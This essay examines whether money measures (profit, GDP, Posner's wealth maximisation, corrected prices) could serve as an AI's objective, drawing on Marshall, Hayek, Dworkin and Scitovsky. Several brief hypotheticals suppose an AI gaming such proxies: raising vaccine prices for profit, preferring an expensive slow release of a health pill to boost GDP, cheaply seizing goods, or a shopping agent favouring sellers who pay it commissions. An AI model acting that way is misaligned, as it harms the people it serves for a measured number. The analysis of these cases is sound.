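# Economic value as a measure of the good an AI should promote

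## What prices, wealth and surplus measure

People who build an AI system usually have to specify a quantity for it to increase, which engineers call its objective function. For a chess program this might be games won, and for a trading program the balance of an account. There is no equally obvious quantity for a system that should do good in general. One candidate is money, in which case the AI would try to raise profits, wealth or the total output of the economy.

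Economic value is an attractive measure partly because a program can add up dollars. The economist Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describes market prices as generally "objective, single-dimensional and unambiguous", while each person's ethical values are subjective, many-sided and sometimes unspoken. Prices also carry some moral information, since buyers back their preferences with money they could have spent elsewhere. In Korinek's example, the market will supply eggs from humanely raised chickens if enough shoppers insist on them. But things that nobody trades have no price, and shoppers can't pay extra to avoid a cruelty that the seller hides from them. Money would therefore be a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about, and people disagree about how good a proxy it is.

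Some hold that wealth is the right measure. The American judge Richard Posner defended this view, defining wealth as the money value of everything in a society, counted at what people would pay for it or, if they own it, accept for it. Others treat prices as a guide that needs correcting. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), for example, keeps price, profit and growth as "partial signals" of people's lasting capability to flourish. Still others hold that some kinds of worth have no price, even a corrected one. All sides use the same few economic terms, and it matters which one a person means when proposing "money" as the goal.

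### Why water is cheap

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that "value" can mean either a thing's usefulness, which he called value in use, or its power to buy other things, which he called value in exchange. A thing can have a lot of one and little of the other. Water is as useful as anything but can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond can be exchanged for a great deal despite having hardly any use.

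The way prices form explains the puzzle. If the buyers of a good line up with those willing to pay the most first, and the sellers with those willing to accept the least first, trades happen down the two lines until the next buyer would pay less than the next seller would accept. In a competitive market, everybody pays roughly the price at which trading stops, even the buyers at the front who would have paid far more. Economists say that the price forms at the margin, meaning at the last unit sold. The first litres of water a person gets each day keep them alive, and the last ones rinse a car. Someone with a working tap already has the vital litres and will pay little for more. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to somebody who wants it badly.

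In *Consumer surplus*, Ekelund and Hébert (1985) trace this answer to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who compared two cities in 1853. A stream runs through one, where water has no exchange value. The other is under siege and so short of water that no inhabitant would trade a litre even for a diamond. Water is equally necessary to life in both cities, and only the quantity differs. Some twenty years later, Jevons, Menger and Walras independently built a general theory of consumer behaviour on what Econlib calls marginal utility, the benefit a person gets from one more unit.

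Buyers who would have paid more than the price gain the difference, which is called consumer surplus. Marshall's classic illustration, in *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), is a man who would pay 20 shillings for his first pound of tea in a year, 14 for a second, then 10, 6, 4, 3 and finally 2 for a seventh. Tea sells at 2 shillings a pound, so he buys seven pounds and pays 14 shillings for tea that is worth at least 59 to him. His consumer surplus is 45 shillings. The price equals what the seventh pound is worth to him but doesn't show what the first is worth.

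Calculating a surplus requires knowing what people would pay, which nobody observes directly. Marshall admitted that any list of such prices is "highly conjectural" far from the price people are used to, and that the problem is worst for necessities. A person would presumably pay everything they have for the year's first litre of water. Dupuit replied that a rough bound is often enough. If a canal is certainly worth less than six million francs and would cost more than that, nobody should dig it, even if its exact worth is unknown. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has. The engineer Louis Bordas raised this objection against Dupuit in 1847, and Marshall conceded that a pound's worth of satisfaction means much more to a poor man than to a rich one.

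### One vaccine, seven measures

The usual measures of economic value can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a million people would each pay up to $500 for a vaccine that costs $15 to make and sells for $20, and they all buy it. The maker's revenue is $20 million and its profit is $5 million. Each buyer gains $480, the difference between $500 and the price, so consumer surplus is $480 million. Adding the profit gives a total surplus of $485 million, of which the maker keeps about 1%.

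| Measure | In the example | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $20 | How much more the buyers would have paid, and how many of them there are |
| Revenue | $20 million | Costs, and the buyers' gain |
| Profit (revenue minus costs) | $5 million | The buyers' gain, and any effect on outsiders |
| Market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) | $50 million, if investors expect the same profit every year and want a 10% return | All that profit leaves out; it is also a forecast, and may be wrong |
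| Personal wealth (what someone owns minus what they owe) | $25 million, for a founder with half the shares and nothing else | What people can't sell or hold in common |
| GDP (market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period) | Up to $20 million, if all the work happens in one country | The buyers' gain, unpaid work, most damage |
| Total surplus | $485 million | Effects on outsiders, and the difference between a rich person's dollar and a poor person's |

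If the maker now raises the price to $400, all million people still buy, because the vaccine is worth $500 to each of them. Profit rises from $5 million to $385 million. If investors expect that to last, the company's market value and the founder's fortune also rise 77-fold. No more people are vaccinated, and total surplus is still $485 million, because the higher price only moves money from buyers to the maker. (Real buyers differ in what they would pay, so a price of $400 would drive many away and reduce total surplus.) An AI told to maximise profit would favour the increase, while an AI told to maximise total surplus would be indifferent to it.

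The measures can also conflict on whether the vaccine is worth making at all. Suppose that developing it costs a further $50 million. At a price of $20, the maker would lose $45 million, so a profit-seeker would not develop it. Yet buyers and the maker together would have gained $435 million after development costs.

Marshall pointed out that a measure of personal wealth omits many things happiness depends on, including health, the free gifts of nature and the things a community owns together. A person who moves from a filthy, unlit city to a clean, well-lit one may be much better off even if their bank balance stays the same.

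### Effects on people outside the sale

Even the $485 million covers only the maker and the buyers. A vaccine may also protect a recipient's neighbours, who pay nothing. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Korinek's simplest example is a factory whose output is valuable but whose pollution costs society more than that output sells for. Each sale looks like a gain, but the world would be better off if the factory closed. When other people benefit from an idea without paying its maker, the externality is called a spillover, and inventors may collect only a small part of what their ideas are worth.

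A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that the provider can't withhold from people who don't pay. Street lighting and the end of an epidemic are examples. Since people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let others pay, and a private seller finds it hard to charge for the good even if it is very valuable.

Covid vaccines provide real figures to compare with the invented ones. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year brought the world $17.4 trillion of benefit, or more than $5,800 per course. Buyers paid between $6 and $40 per course. As with water, part of this gap exists because the first units did far more good than later ones. In their model, the first billion courses of capacity brought $10.5 trillion of benefit,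 the second $4.5 trillion and the third $2.4 trillion. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even a fifth billion would have added about $0.9 trillion, or $900 per course, which is more than twenty times the highest price.

Much of the remainder is plausibly externality. Costa-Font, Rudisill and colleagues (2021), in *Social v market value how much is a COVID vaccine worth?*, found that people in the United States, Britain, Spain and Italy were willing to pay between $100 and $200 for a vaccine, well above the price but well below the social estimates, which include reopened businesses and schools as well as other people's health. The comparison is rough because the survey dates from July 2020, before there was a vaccine to buy, and because Castillo and colleagues assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost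 output alone. Using only lost output, the fifth billion still comes to about $400 a course.

### Why goods that become nearly free fade from GDP

The makers of gross domestic product (GDP), the measure that governments watch most closely, never offered it as a measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, told the US Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income (quoted in a brief by the International Panel on Social Progress, IPSP 2026). In its draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the manual for such statistics, the United Nations still warns against reading GDP as a direct measure of well-being. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* repeats the familiar complaints that GDP excludes volunteering and unpaid care for children and the elderly, and that spending on repairs after an accident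 or a flood can raise it.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, set those complaints aside and found another problem. US real GDP, which is meant to exclude price changes, has grown about sixfold since 1960. That seems far too low for a period that produced the laptop, the smartphone and the internet.

Wentworth's explanation uses an economy with two goods, apples and brass. In year 0 each costs $1 a unit, and people consume three units of each. Then someone finds a better way to make brass. Its price drops to 10 cents and people consume 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. To compare real output in the two years, a statistician has to value both at the same prices. At year 0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year 1 prices, it grows from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but brass counts for less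 at its lower price. Wentworth notes that statisticians who use fixed prices usually pick those of a recent year.

Many countries no longer use fixed prices. The United States switched in 1996 to chaining, which compares each year with the next and links the results, and readers of the essay pointed out that most rich countries do something similar. For apples and brass, the American formula takes the geometric mean of the two answers and gives growth by a factor of about 2.02. Chaining helps in the year of the breakthrough, but less and less afterwards, because spending on brass has halved, from $3 to $1.50. If brass output rose fivefold and spending on it halved every year for ten years, output would end up almost ten million times higher, and people would spend a third of a cent on brass against $3 on apples. A further fivefold increase, valued at the prices of the day, would then add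 only about 0.4% to GDP.

A reader commenting on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that GDP should work this way. A price shows what one more unit is worth to people compared with other things, so over short periods a price-weighted index gives each improvement its proper weight. A good that becomes cheaper doesn't always lose weight in the index. If brass became ten times cheaper and people bought ten times as much, spending on brass, and therefore its weight, would stay the same. Wentworth accepted that GDP works as a measure of consumer value only at the margin, and limited his own claim to cases in which the price falls by more than consumption rises. With that limit, his claim seems right.

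Using old prices doesn't fix the measure either. Another reader remarked that a businessman in 1960 might have given a hundred houses for one iPhone, but nobody could have sold a hundred iPhones at that price. Marshall's example of the tea drinker shows why both methods fail. His seven pounds of tea come to 140 shillings at the price he would pay for the first pound, and to 14 at the market price. They are worth at least 59 shillings to him, and none of the prices he would pay for a pound, from 20 shillings down to 2, gives that figure when multiplied by seven. In an update to the essay, Wentworth concluded that price is not a great proxy for value.

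A reader with the username maximkazhenkov offered an extreme example, a pill that gives everyone thirty more years of health. If the pill starts out very expensive and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot. If it is very cheap from the start, it adds little to GDP directly and puts much of the healthcare industry out of business, so the statistics might show the economy shrinking. An AI with GDP as its objective function would have reason to prefer the slow, expensive release.

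AI is now a good of this kind. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. At those rates, a given amount of AI output took roughly a tenth as much spending as it had a year earlier.

Some economists have tried to measure the surplus directly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the least users would accept was $124.50 on average. Multiplied by twelve months and 115 million users, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025,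 so a measure based on sales would miss most of the benefit. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the surplus at $183 billion, because the number of users had grown since March even though the average user's valuation had fallen slightly.

These totals are much less certain than a sales figure. The question was hypothetical, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500, so the true average may be higher. Half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for $11.40 or less, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the $172 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also left out the companies' profits and every externality, such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery.

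## The case for wealth as the measure of the good, and its critics

Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who became a federal appeals judge in 1981, first proposed in *Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory* (1979) that judges should choose the rule that maximises society's wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Philosophy* distinguishes Posner's claim that the common law is efficient from his claim that it ought to be. A rule is efficient in this sense if it maximises society's total willingness to pay. Only the claim about what the law ought to do matters for choosing an AI's goal.

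Posner measures wealth by the dollar value people place on things, not by how much money they hold. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990) he imagined a stamp collection that its owner values at $90 and another person values at $100. If the second person buys it, society's wealth rises by $10, whatever price they agree on. GDP might count the sale as $100 or leave it out. Posner's measure is therefore close to total surplus, except that it also covers things nobody trades, such as clean air, at the price people would put on them if they could trade. As with total surplus in the vaccine example, an AI pursuing it would gain nothing just by raising a price. Anyone who wants to give an AI a goal measured in money should probably start from this version, because it avoids the worst mistakes of profit and GDP.

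### Why Posner preferred wealth to happiness

The obvious rival to wealth is happiness, which utilitarians want to maximise. Posner thought happiness had two serious defects as a standard. Nobody can measure it well enough to add one person's to another's, and the total includes pleasures that deserve no weight. He imagined one man who spends his free time pulling the wings off flies and another who feeds pigeons. If the first has a greater capacity for pleasure, and the flies' suffering doesn't outweigh his extra pleasure, a consistent utilitarian has to call him the better man.

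Posner argues that wealth does better on both counts. People reveal what they would pay whenever they buy or refuse to buy something, and anyone who wants something from others has to offer them something in return. In a wealth-maximising society, a sadist would have to buy his victims' consent, and most sadists would soon run out of money. A thief adds nothing to wealth by enjoying what he stole, however much he enjoys it.

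Posner's view therefore differs from utilitarianism in the importance it gives to productive work for others. A carpenter who earns $50,000 has sold his work to customers, most of whom valued it at more than they paid. They keep the difference, called the consumer surplus, so the carpenter puts more into society than he takes out. Posner inferred that a society that pursues wealth will reward honesty, diligence and keeping promises, because these make trade cheaper.

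This is an advantage over a crude sum of pleasures, but part of it depends on trade taking place. Posner also wanted judges to imitate the market where bargaining is too expensive. In one of his cases, a factory's pollution has lowered the value of nearby homes by $2 million, and the factory could stop polluting only by moving, which would cost $3 million. A wealth-maximising judge lets the factory stay. The homeowners get nothing, nobody has asked for their consent, and the judge has estimated both figures rather than observed them in a sale.

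### Would people agree to it in advance?

In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, Posner (1980) answered the homeowners' case by arguing that people can consent to a loss before it happens. Someone who buys a ticket in an honest lottery and loses has no complaint. Similarly, someone who buys a house where a factory may open will usually have paid less for it, and the discount compensates them in advance.

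Most people never expressly consent to the legal rules they live under, so Posner relied on implied consent. His main example is car accident law. Under a negligence rule, a driver who injures someone pays only if the driver was careless, while under strict liability the driver always pays. If negligence costs less overall, counting both drivers' liability insurance and everyone's insurance against their own injuries, people who might end up on either side of an accident would choose it, even though some of them will later be hurt by careful drivers and collect nothing.

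Simple arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose a court or government adopts 100 efficient rules, and each gives a person an even chance of gaining $3 or losing $2. On average, the person gains $50 in total and has less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. The British economist John Hicks made a similar argument in 1941, that if a society always chose the changes with the larger total gain, nearly everyone would probably be better off after enough time.

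But the result depends on the losses being spread across people. Someone who loses in 70 cases out of 100 ends up $50 poorer on average, and would be foolish to agree to the series. Poor people are likely to be in that position because they can't bid much for the outcomes they want.

In *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), the American philosopher Jules Coleman raised a more basic objection, that compensation is different from consent. If a city demolishes a house and pays the owner its full value, the owner has been compensated but may have objected throughout. The loser of a lottery did consent, but he did so by buying the ticket, not by getting fair odds.

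Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who became Posner's best-known critic, doubted that imaginary consent counts for anything by itself. In a 1973 essay on John Rawls, he described an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin used the same reasoning against Posner in *Why Efficiency?* (1980).

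That seems right. The fact that a person would have agreed to a rule is at most evidence that the rule was a good bet for them. If so, the argument for efficient rules is that they improve people's prospects. That is still a decent argument, but it rests on welfare rather than consent, and Posner had hoped to avoid relying on welfare.

### What prices know

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made a different argument for relying on money. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he asked how an economy could make good use of everything its members know. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of a house that will stand vacant for a month. Nobody collects such facts in one place, and many would be out of date before anyone could.

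Hayek uses tin to show how prices help. If a mine closes, or somebody discovers a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes look for more of the materials they need. Hardly any of them know why tin went up, and they don't need to, because they can learn from the price the one fact that matters for their decision, that tin is now worth more somewhere else.

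This is a strong reason to take prices seriously. If a ministry or an AI planned an economy without looking at the price of tin, it would need another way to learn how badly millions of people want tin. An AI could process far more reports than a ministry could in 1945, but many of the facts don't exist until somebody has to choose, and people who are only asked how much they need something have an incentive to exaggerate.

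Hayek's argument supports *using* prices much more than it supports maximising a sum of money. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he denied that a market order serves any single scale of ends or that its rewards follow merit. His argument even counts against Posner's imitation markets, because the judge in the factory case has no price to go by and must guess what quiet and clean air are worth to each household. Hayek thought no central authority had that kind of knowledge. The economist Mario Rizzo made this objection to Posner in *The Mirage of Efficiency* (1980).

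### Efficiency as deal-making

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defends efficiency without claiming that wealth is good in itself. He has long complained on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that people overrate moral argument in policy discussions. Critics often accuse economists of using a naive theory of morality, and in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* (2018) he replies that policy discussions don't have to be about morality, because behaving morally is only one of many things people want. He argues that an adviser can help people find deals that give each party more of what it wants, and that economists' usual tools are well suited to this.

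Suppose one town wants a road and the next town wants quiet. They could debate for years which claim is more just. An economist would ask how much each town values what it wants, and whether one could pay the other. Moral concerns still count, in proportion to what people will give up for them. If the first town's residents care about their neighbours' sleep, they can show it by accepting a smaller road.

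The approach is appealing for an AI that serves people who disagree about ethics, because nobody has to accept anyone else's moral theory. But a deal protects only the people who take part in it. Future people and animals can't make offers, so their interests matter only as far as somebody else will pay for them. And if a policy's losers are never compensated, it isn't a deal, however large the total gain. Hanson's argument works best where the payments are made, or where so many policies are chosen this way that the gains and losses even out.

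### Derek's book

None of this settles whether more wealth is good in itself. Dworkin (1980) argued in *Is Wealth a Value?* that it isn't, with an example. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. They could agree on a price, but haggling takes time and trouble. A tyrant, T, can transfer the book with less of both. T takes it from Derek and gives it to Amartya, and Derek gets nothing.

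By Posner's definition, society is now $1 richer, because the book has gone from somebody who values it at $2 to somebody who values it at $3. Dworkin then asks whether society is better in *any* respect after the transfer, so that there is some gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek. He thinks most people will answer no.

Dworkin's second version of the example rules out the possibility that Amartya would enjoy the book more, as his higher offer suggests. Derek is poor, ill and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and contented and would spend $3 on the small chance that he will read it some day. The transfer still adds $1 to social wealth, although it makes people less happy in total.

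Dworkin distinguished four claims about wealth. It might be the only thing that makes a society better, or one valuable thing among several. It might be valuable only as a means to other things. Or it might be a useful false target, meaning that people get more of what they really want by aiming at wealth instead. The book example challenges only the first two claims, which treat wealth as valuable in itself. Whether wealth is a good means or a good false target is a question of fact that the example can't settle.

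The example easily defeats the claim that wealth is the *only* value, because almost everybody thinks that the treatment of Derek matters. It may not defeat the more modest claim. A defender could say that readers overlook a real but tiny improvement because the theft is so conspicuous and a dollar is so little.

To check this, suppose there is no theft because neither man owns the book. It has washed up on a beach, and both have an equal claim to it and would enjoy it equally. Amartya would pay more only because he has more money. It is hard to think of even a slight reason to give it to him. If he would enjoy it more, the reason would be his greater enjoyment rather than his willingness to pay.

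As another check, suppose Amartya buys the book for $2.50. Wealth rises by $1, just as it did when T took the book, but this time something has clearly improved, because each man prefers his new position to his old one. The rise in wealth therefore can't be what makes the sale better than the seizure.

A defender of wealth could reply that it is good only when people create it through voluntary exchange, much as praise might be good only if it is sincere. Dworkin's example doesn't rule this out. But a conditional value like this couldn't serve as an objective function stated in dollars, because the same dollar would count in one case and not in the other. The example therefore gives good reason to think that wealth has no value *in itself*, though wealth may still usually be worth having, which the example does nothing to challenge.

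### Who owns what before anyone can pay

Coleman and Dworkin also thought that Posner's theory is circular. People can offer money for things only if they already own something, and the price they demand for a thing depends on whether it is already theirs. So nobody's wealth can be calculated without first specifying who owns what, but Posner also wanted to use wealth to decide who should own what.

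For small things this hardly matters. Derek might want $2 for his book but pay only $1.90 for it if it were Amartya's. The problem is serious when the right is most of what a person has. A free woman might refuse to sell herself into slavery for less than $5 million. If no buyer would offer more than $600,000, she remains free, and this maximises wealth. But if she starts out as a slave whose owner will release her for $600,000, and she has no property and can borrow only $300,000 against her future wages, then wealth is maximised when she remains a slave.

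Posner answered by assigning the right to a person's labour to that person, as its "natural owner", because free people generally work better and slaves would therefore tend to buy their freedom anyway. Giving a right to its likely buyer from the start saves everyone the cost of the transaction. His answer may often be correct as a matter of history, but it makes the case against slavery depend on an estimate of productivity, and in the example above that estimate favours slavery.

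Dorf on Law's *A New Buchanan/Dorf Paper Explains Why We Don't See More Conflict* (2020) takes the objection further, concluding that calling a state of the world efficient is "essentially empty". It points out that a society without an inheritance tax will build more yachts than one with a heavy tax, and a society with slavery will make more manacles than one without. Each looks inefficient when judged by the other's prices, and any set of laws is efficient if it is used as the baseline.

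That conclusion is too strong for ordinary cases. If a port leaves fruit to rot because of a lost form, that is wasteful under any familiar system of property. But the conclusion is about right for questions as basic as who owns land, labour or inherited fortunes. An AI that took today's prices as given would also accept today's answers to those questions, without anyone having argued for them.

Posner had presented wealth as a compromise that gives some weight to people's satisfactions and some to their consent. In *Wealth Maximization as a Normative Principle*, Anthony Kronman (1980) replied that a person who cares about either of these should pursue it directly. In the factory case, the judge neither asks the homeowners for consent nor checks whether the decision makes people happier, so it is unclear what the compromise has preserved.

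Kronman also objected that the principle favours people who are already fortunate. Someone born with a talent that others will pay for can bid more for everything else, including legal rights. Posner considered productive people deserving because they benefit others, but Kronman argued that much of their productivity is unearned.

### A test that approves a change and its reversal

Nearly every real policy has losers, so economists need a way to compare gains with losses. Many would prefer to consider only Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Glick and Lozada, two economists critical of the Chicago approach, note that this standard is useless in a courtroom, where one side has to lose.

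In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor suggested a weaker test. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Kaldor argued that economists could recommend such a change if the winners gained enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. He thought it was a political question whether the winners should actually pay. Hicks endorsed the idea the same year, and a change that passes the test is now called a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. T's seizure of Derek's book passes easily because Amartya could pay Derek $2.50 and still be better off, even though he doesn't pay him.

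In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky, a Hungarian-born economist, found that the test can give contradictory results. A change can pass the test, and once the change has been made, reversing it can pass too.

In an imagined village of two people, Ann grows wheat and Ben keeps a cow. As the land is now divided, Ann has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. The village council is considering turning part of Ann's field into pasture, which would leave Ann with one loaf and Ben with two cheeses. Both prefer more food to less, and both would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either.

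| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| After the change | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |
| After the change, if Ben gave Ann a cheese | 1 loaf and 1 cheese | 1 cheese |
| Back to the old division, if Ann gave Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf and 1 cheese |

The change makes Ben better off and Ann worse off. But Ben could give Ann one of his cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and Ben would still have the one cheese he started with. So the change passes the test, and the council goes ahead. The test doesn't require Ben to actually give Ann the cheese, and he keeps both.

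Next year somebody proposes changing back. Ann would gain and Ben would lose, but Ann could give Ben one of her two loaves. He would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and Ann would still have one loaf. So the reversal also passes the test. A council that followed the test could switch the land between pasture and crops every year and count each change as an improvement.

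Counting in money doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that before the change, when cheese is scarce, cheese costs $2 and a loaf costs $1. The village's food is then worth $4, and the food it would have after the change would be worth $5 at the same prices. After the change, loaves are scarce and the prices swap, so the new food is worth $4 and the old food would be worth $5. Whichever arrangement the village has, the other one looks richer at current prices. The same problem arose in the economy of apples and brass.

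Scitovsky proposed that economists should approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Under this rule, neither arrangement in the village would beat the other, which seems right. But in 1955 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that every change in a series can pass this double test and the series can still lead back to the starting point.

The reversal happens because the change is large enough to alter what things are worth. A judge who applies the test to a lawsuit over a fence is unlikely to encounter it, since the ruling won't change the price of bread. A plan that reorganises an entire economy does change prices, so the test's result may reverse in the kind of case where a reliable measure of progress is most needed.

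Glick and Lozada add that most scholars of law and economics claim to rely on Kaldor and Hicks but actually use the nineteenth-century idea of consumer surplus. The economist Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the two can give different results. The winners' willingness to pay can exceed what the losers would need even when the winners could not compensate them, because paying the compensation would itself change prices. Total surplus is therefore only a rough guide to whether a change passes the compensation test, which is itself only a rough guide to whether things have improved.

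### What Posner kept and what he gave up

Kronman was originally going to comment on Dworkin's paper for a 1980 symposium, but his comment grew into a separate article, and Posner instead replied to both critics as "their principal target". Posner developed his position further in *The Economics of Justice* (1981).

Posner's theory does have a good practical answer to the case of Derek's book. He wanted the law to imitate the market only where bargaining is too expensive, and two people can easily bargain over a book. If officials could seize things whenever somebody else might value them more, people would spend heavily on locks and hiding places and buy fewer books, so the policy would make society poorer. This argument is convincing about governments, but it does not answer Dworkin's question of whether the extra dollar would be worth anything if the seizure really were that cheap. It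 is also less reassuring about a very capable AI, which might transfer goods at much lower cost than any official could.

Over time Posner came to defend wealth mostly as a means. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* he admitted that wealth maximisation, like utilitarianism, treats people like cells of a single organism, whose welfare matters only for the sake of the whole. He wrote that the strongest argument for it was pragmatic rather than moral. Countries with fairly free markets tend to be richer, and their people tend to have more political rights and dignity and to be more content. Aiming at wealth may therefore be the most direct way to reach various moral ends.

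Posner went further in *Overcoming Law* (1995), listing things that economic reasoning alone might support, including torture, gladiatorial contests and the enforcement of contracts to sell oneself into slavery. He wanted liberal principles and a pragmatic sense of what works to constrain it. By then he had conceded most of Dworkin's argument in *Is Wealth a Value?*, treating wealth as a guide that other values could overrule.

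Some later writers think he meant this all along. Truth on the Market's *The Evaluative Emptiness of the Economic Approach to Law* argues that efficiency describes how a model's parts fit together, doesn't rank societies, and was never meant to justify anything. On this reading, Posner offered wealth maximisation as a rule for deciding cases, whose authority came from liberal commitments he held independently. Critics and defenders thus agree that calling something "efficient" is not in itself a moral reason to favour it. This reading fits Posner's later views better than his views in 1979, when he presented wealth as an ethical standard to replace happiness.

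Other defenders, including Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard, argued in 1994 that courts should choose efficient rules and leave redistribution to taxes. A legal rule that favours the poor discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, and it also distorts whatever behaviour the rule governs. If a government wants to help people with low incomes, it can usually do so more cheaply by sending them money. The argument gives wealth a large role in setting particular rules, but it depends on somebody actually making the transfers, and on some standard other than wealth for deciding how large they should be.

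The most ambitious recent defence of wealth is the economist Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He proposes maximising the sustainable growth of what he calls Wealth Plus, which is GDP plus leisure, household work and the natural environment. His argument relies on compounding. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, while one that grows by 1% almost triples. Cowen notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

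With differences of that size, puzzles about loaves and cheeses matter much less. Nearly everybody in the faster-growing society will eventually be better off, so there are few losers to compensate, and the richer society is richer at either set of prices. This seems to be the best available reply to Scitovsky, but it helps only with choices that affect long-run growth, and people who lose today may not live to see the benefits. Cowen also limits the pursuit of growth with human rights that are close to absolute. No amount of extra wealth permits anyone to violate them, so T would have to leave Derek's book where it is.

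## The case for correcting prices and keeping them as a guide

Cowen's Wealth Plus corrects GDP for things markets don't price, and most economists who study welfare treat individual prices in a similar way. They agree with Hayek that prices carry information, but think prices go wrong in a few familiar ways. A factory doesn't pay for its smoke, a monopolist charges too much, a buyer can't tell a sound used car from a bad one, and nobody sells clean air. A government can estimate each error, correct it with a tax, a subsidy or a rule, and leave the rest to the market. An AI built on this view would still measure good in money, but at corrected prices.

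### What the first welfare theorem assumes

The first welfare theorem is the mathematical basis for trusting prices. According to the theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the theorem its modern form in 1951.

To prove this, suppose that some other way of producing and sharing goods would make Carla better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Carla's new basket must cost more than she can spend, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, because if an equally good basket were cheaper, they could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. So the new baskets together cost more than the present ones. But firms already produce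 the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't supply the new baskets.

The proof assumes that people know what they are buying and always want a little more of something. It also assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices. Everything that matters to anybody must have a price too, because otherwise Carla's neighbours could suffer from things that aren't in any basket.

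Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out a less obvious assumption, that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare is at stake. An AI agent that shops for its owner breaks this assumption if its objective differs from the owner's welfare, for example because it favours sellers who pay it a commission. Perrier proves that a version of the theorem still holds if somebody prices or governs such gaps, which adds another condition to an already long list.

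No real economy meets all the conditions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, the outcome is generally inefficient, and a government could in principle improve it even if it knew no more than the traders. Efficiency also does not imply fairness, since an economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient. The theorem is most useful as a checklist of places where prices may be wrong.

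### Why the theorem doesn't cover invention

The theorem concerns goods that people already know how to make. As Korinek notes, it doesn't apply to technological progress, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a free market to choose the most useful inventions.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained much of the problem by treating an invention as information, which costs very little to pass on. Once somebody has found that a certain metal withstands high heat, it would be best to let every engineer use the fact for free. But then nobody would earn anything by discovering it. A patent lets the discoverer charge, but some engineers who could have used the fact will then do without it. Selling an idea without a patent is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its worth until they know it, and then they have no need to pay.

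Arrow therefore expected firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are mostly used in further research. If the discovery about the metal leads someone to test related metals, the first discoverer has contributed to the new findings, but no workable patent law could let the discoverer charge for all of them.

Arrow also showed that even a perfect patent wouldn't solve the problem. In a hypothetical example, the number of units people buy is 100 minus the price in dollars, and competing firms make and sell the product for $60. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge a royalty of $10 on each of 40 units, which comes to $400. Society would have gained $450 if the product had sold at its new cost, so the inventor collects 89% of the possible benefit. Another inventor cuts the cost from $60 to $10. The most profitable royalty is $45, which brings the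 price to $55 and earns $2,025 on 45 units. That is only 62% of the possible benefit of $3,250. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

### Adding what the price leaves out

Economists call a price that reflects the full social value of a good its shadow price. For one more unit of a good:

shadow price = market price + marginal external benefit − marginal external cost

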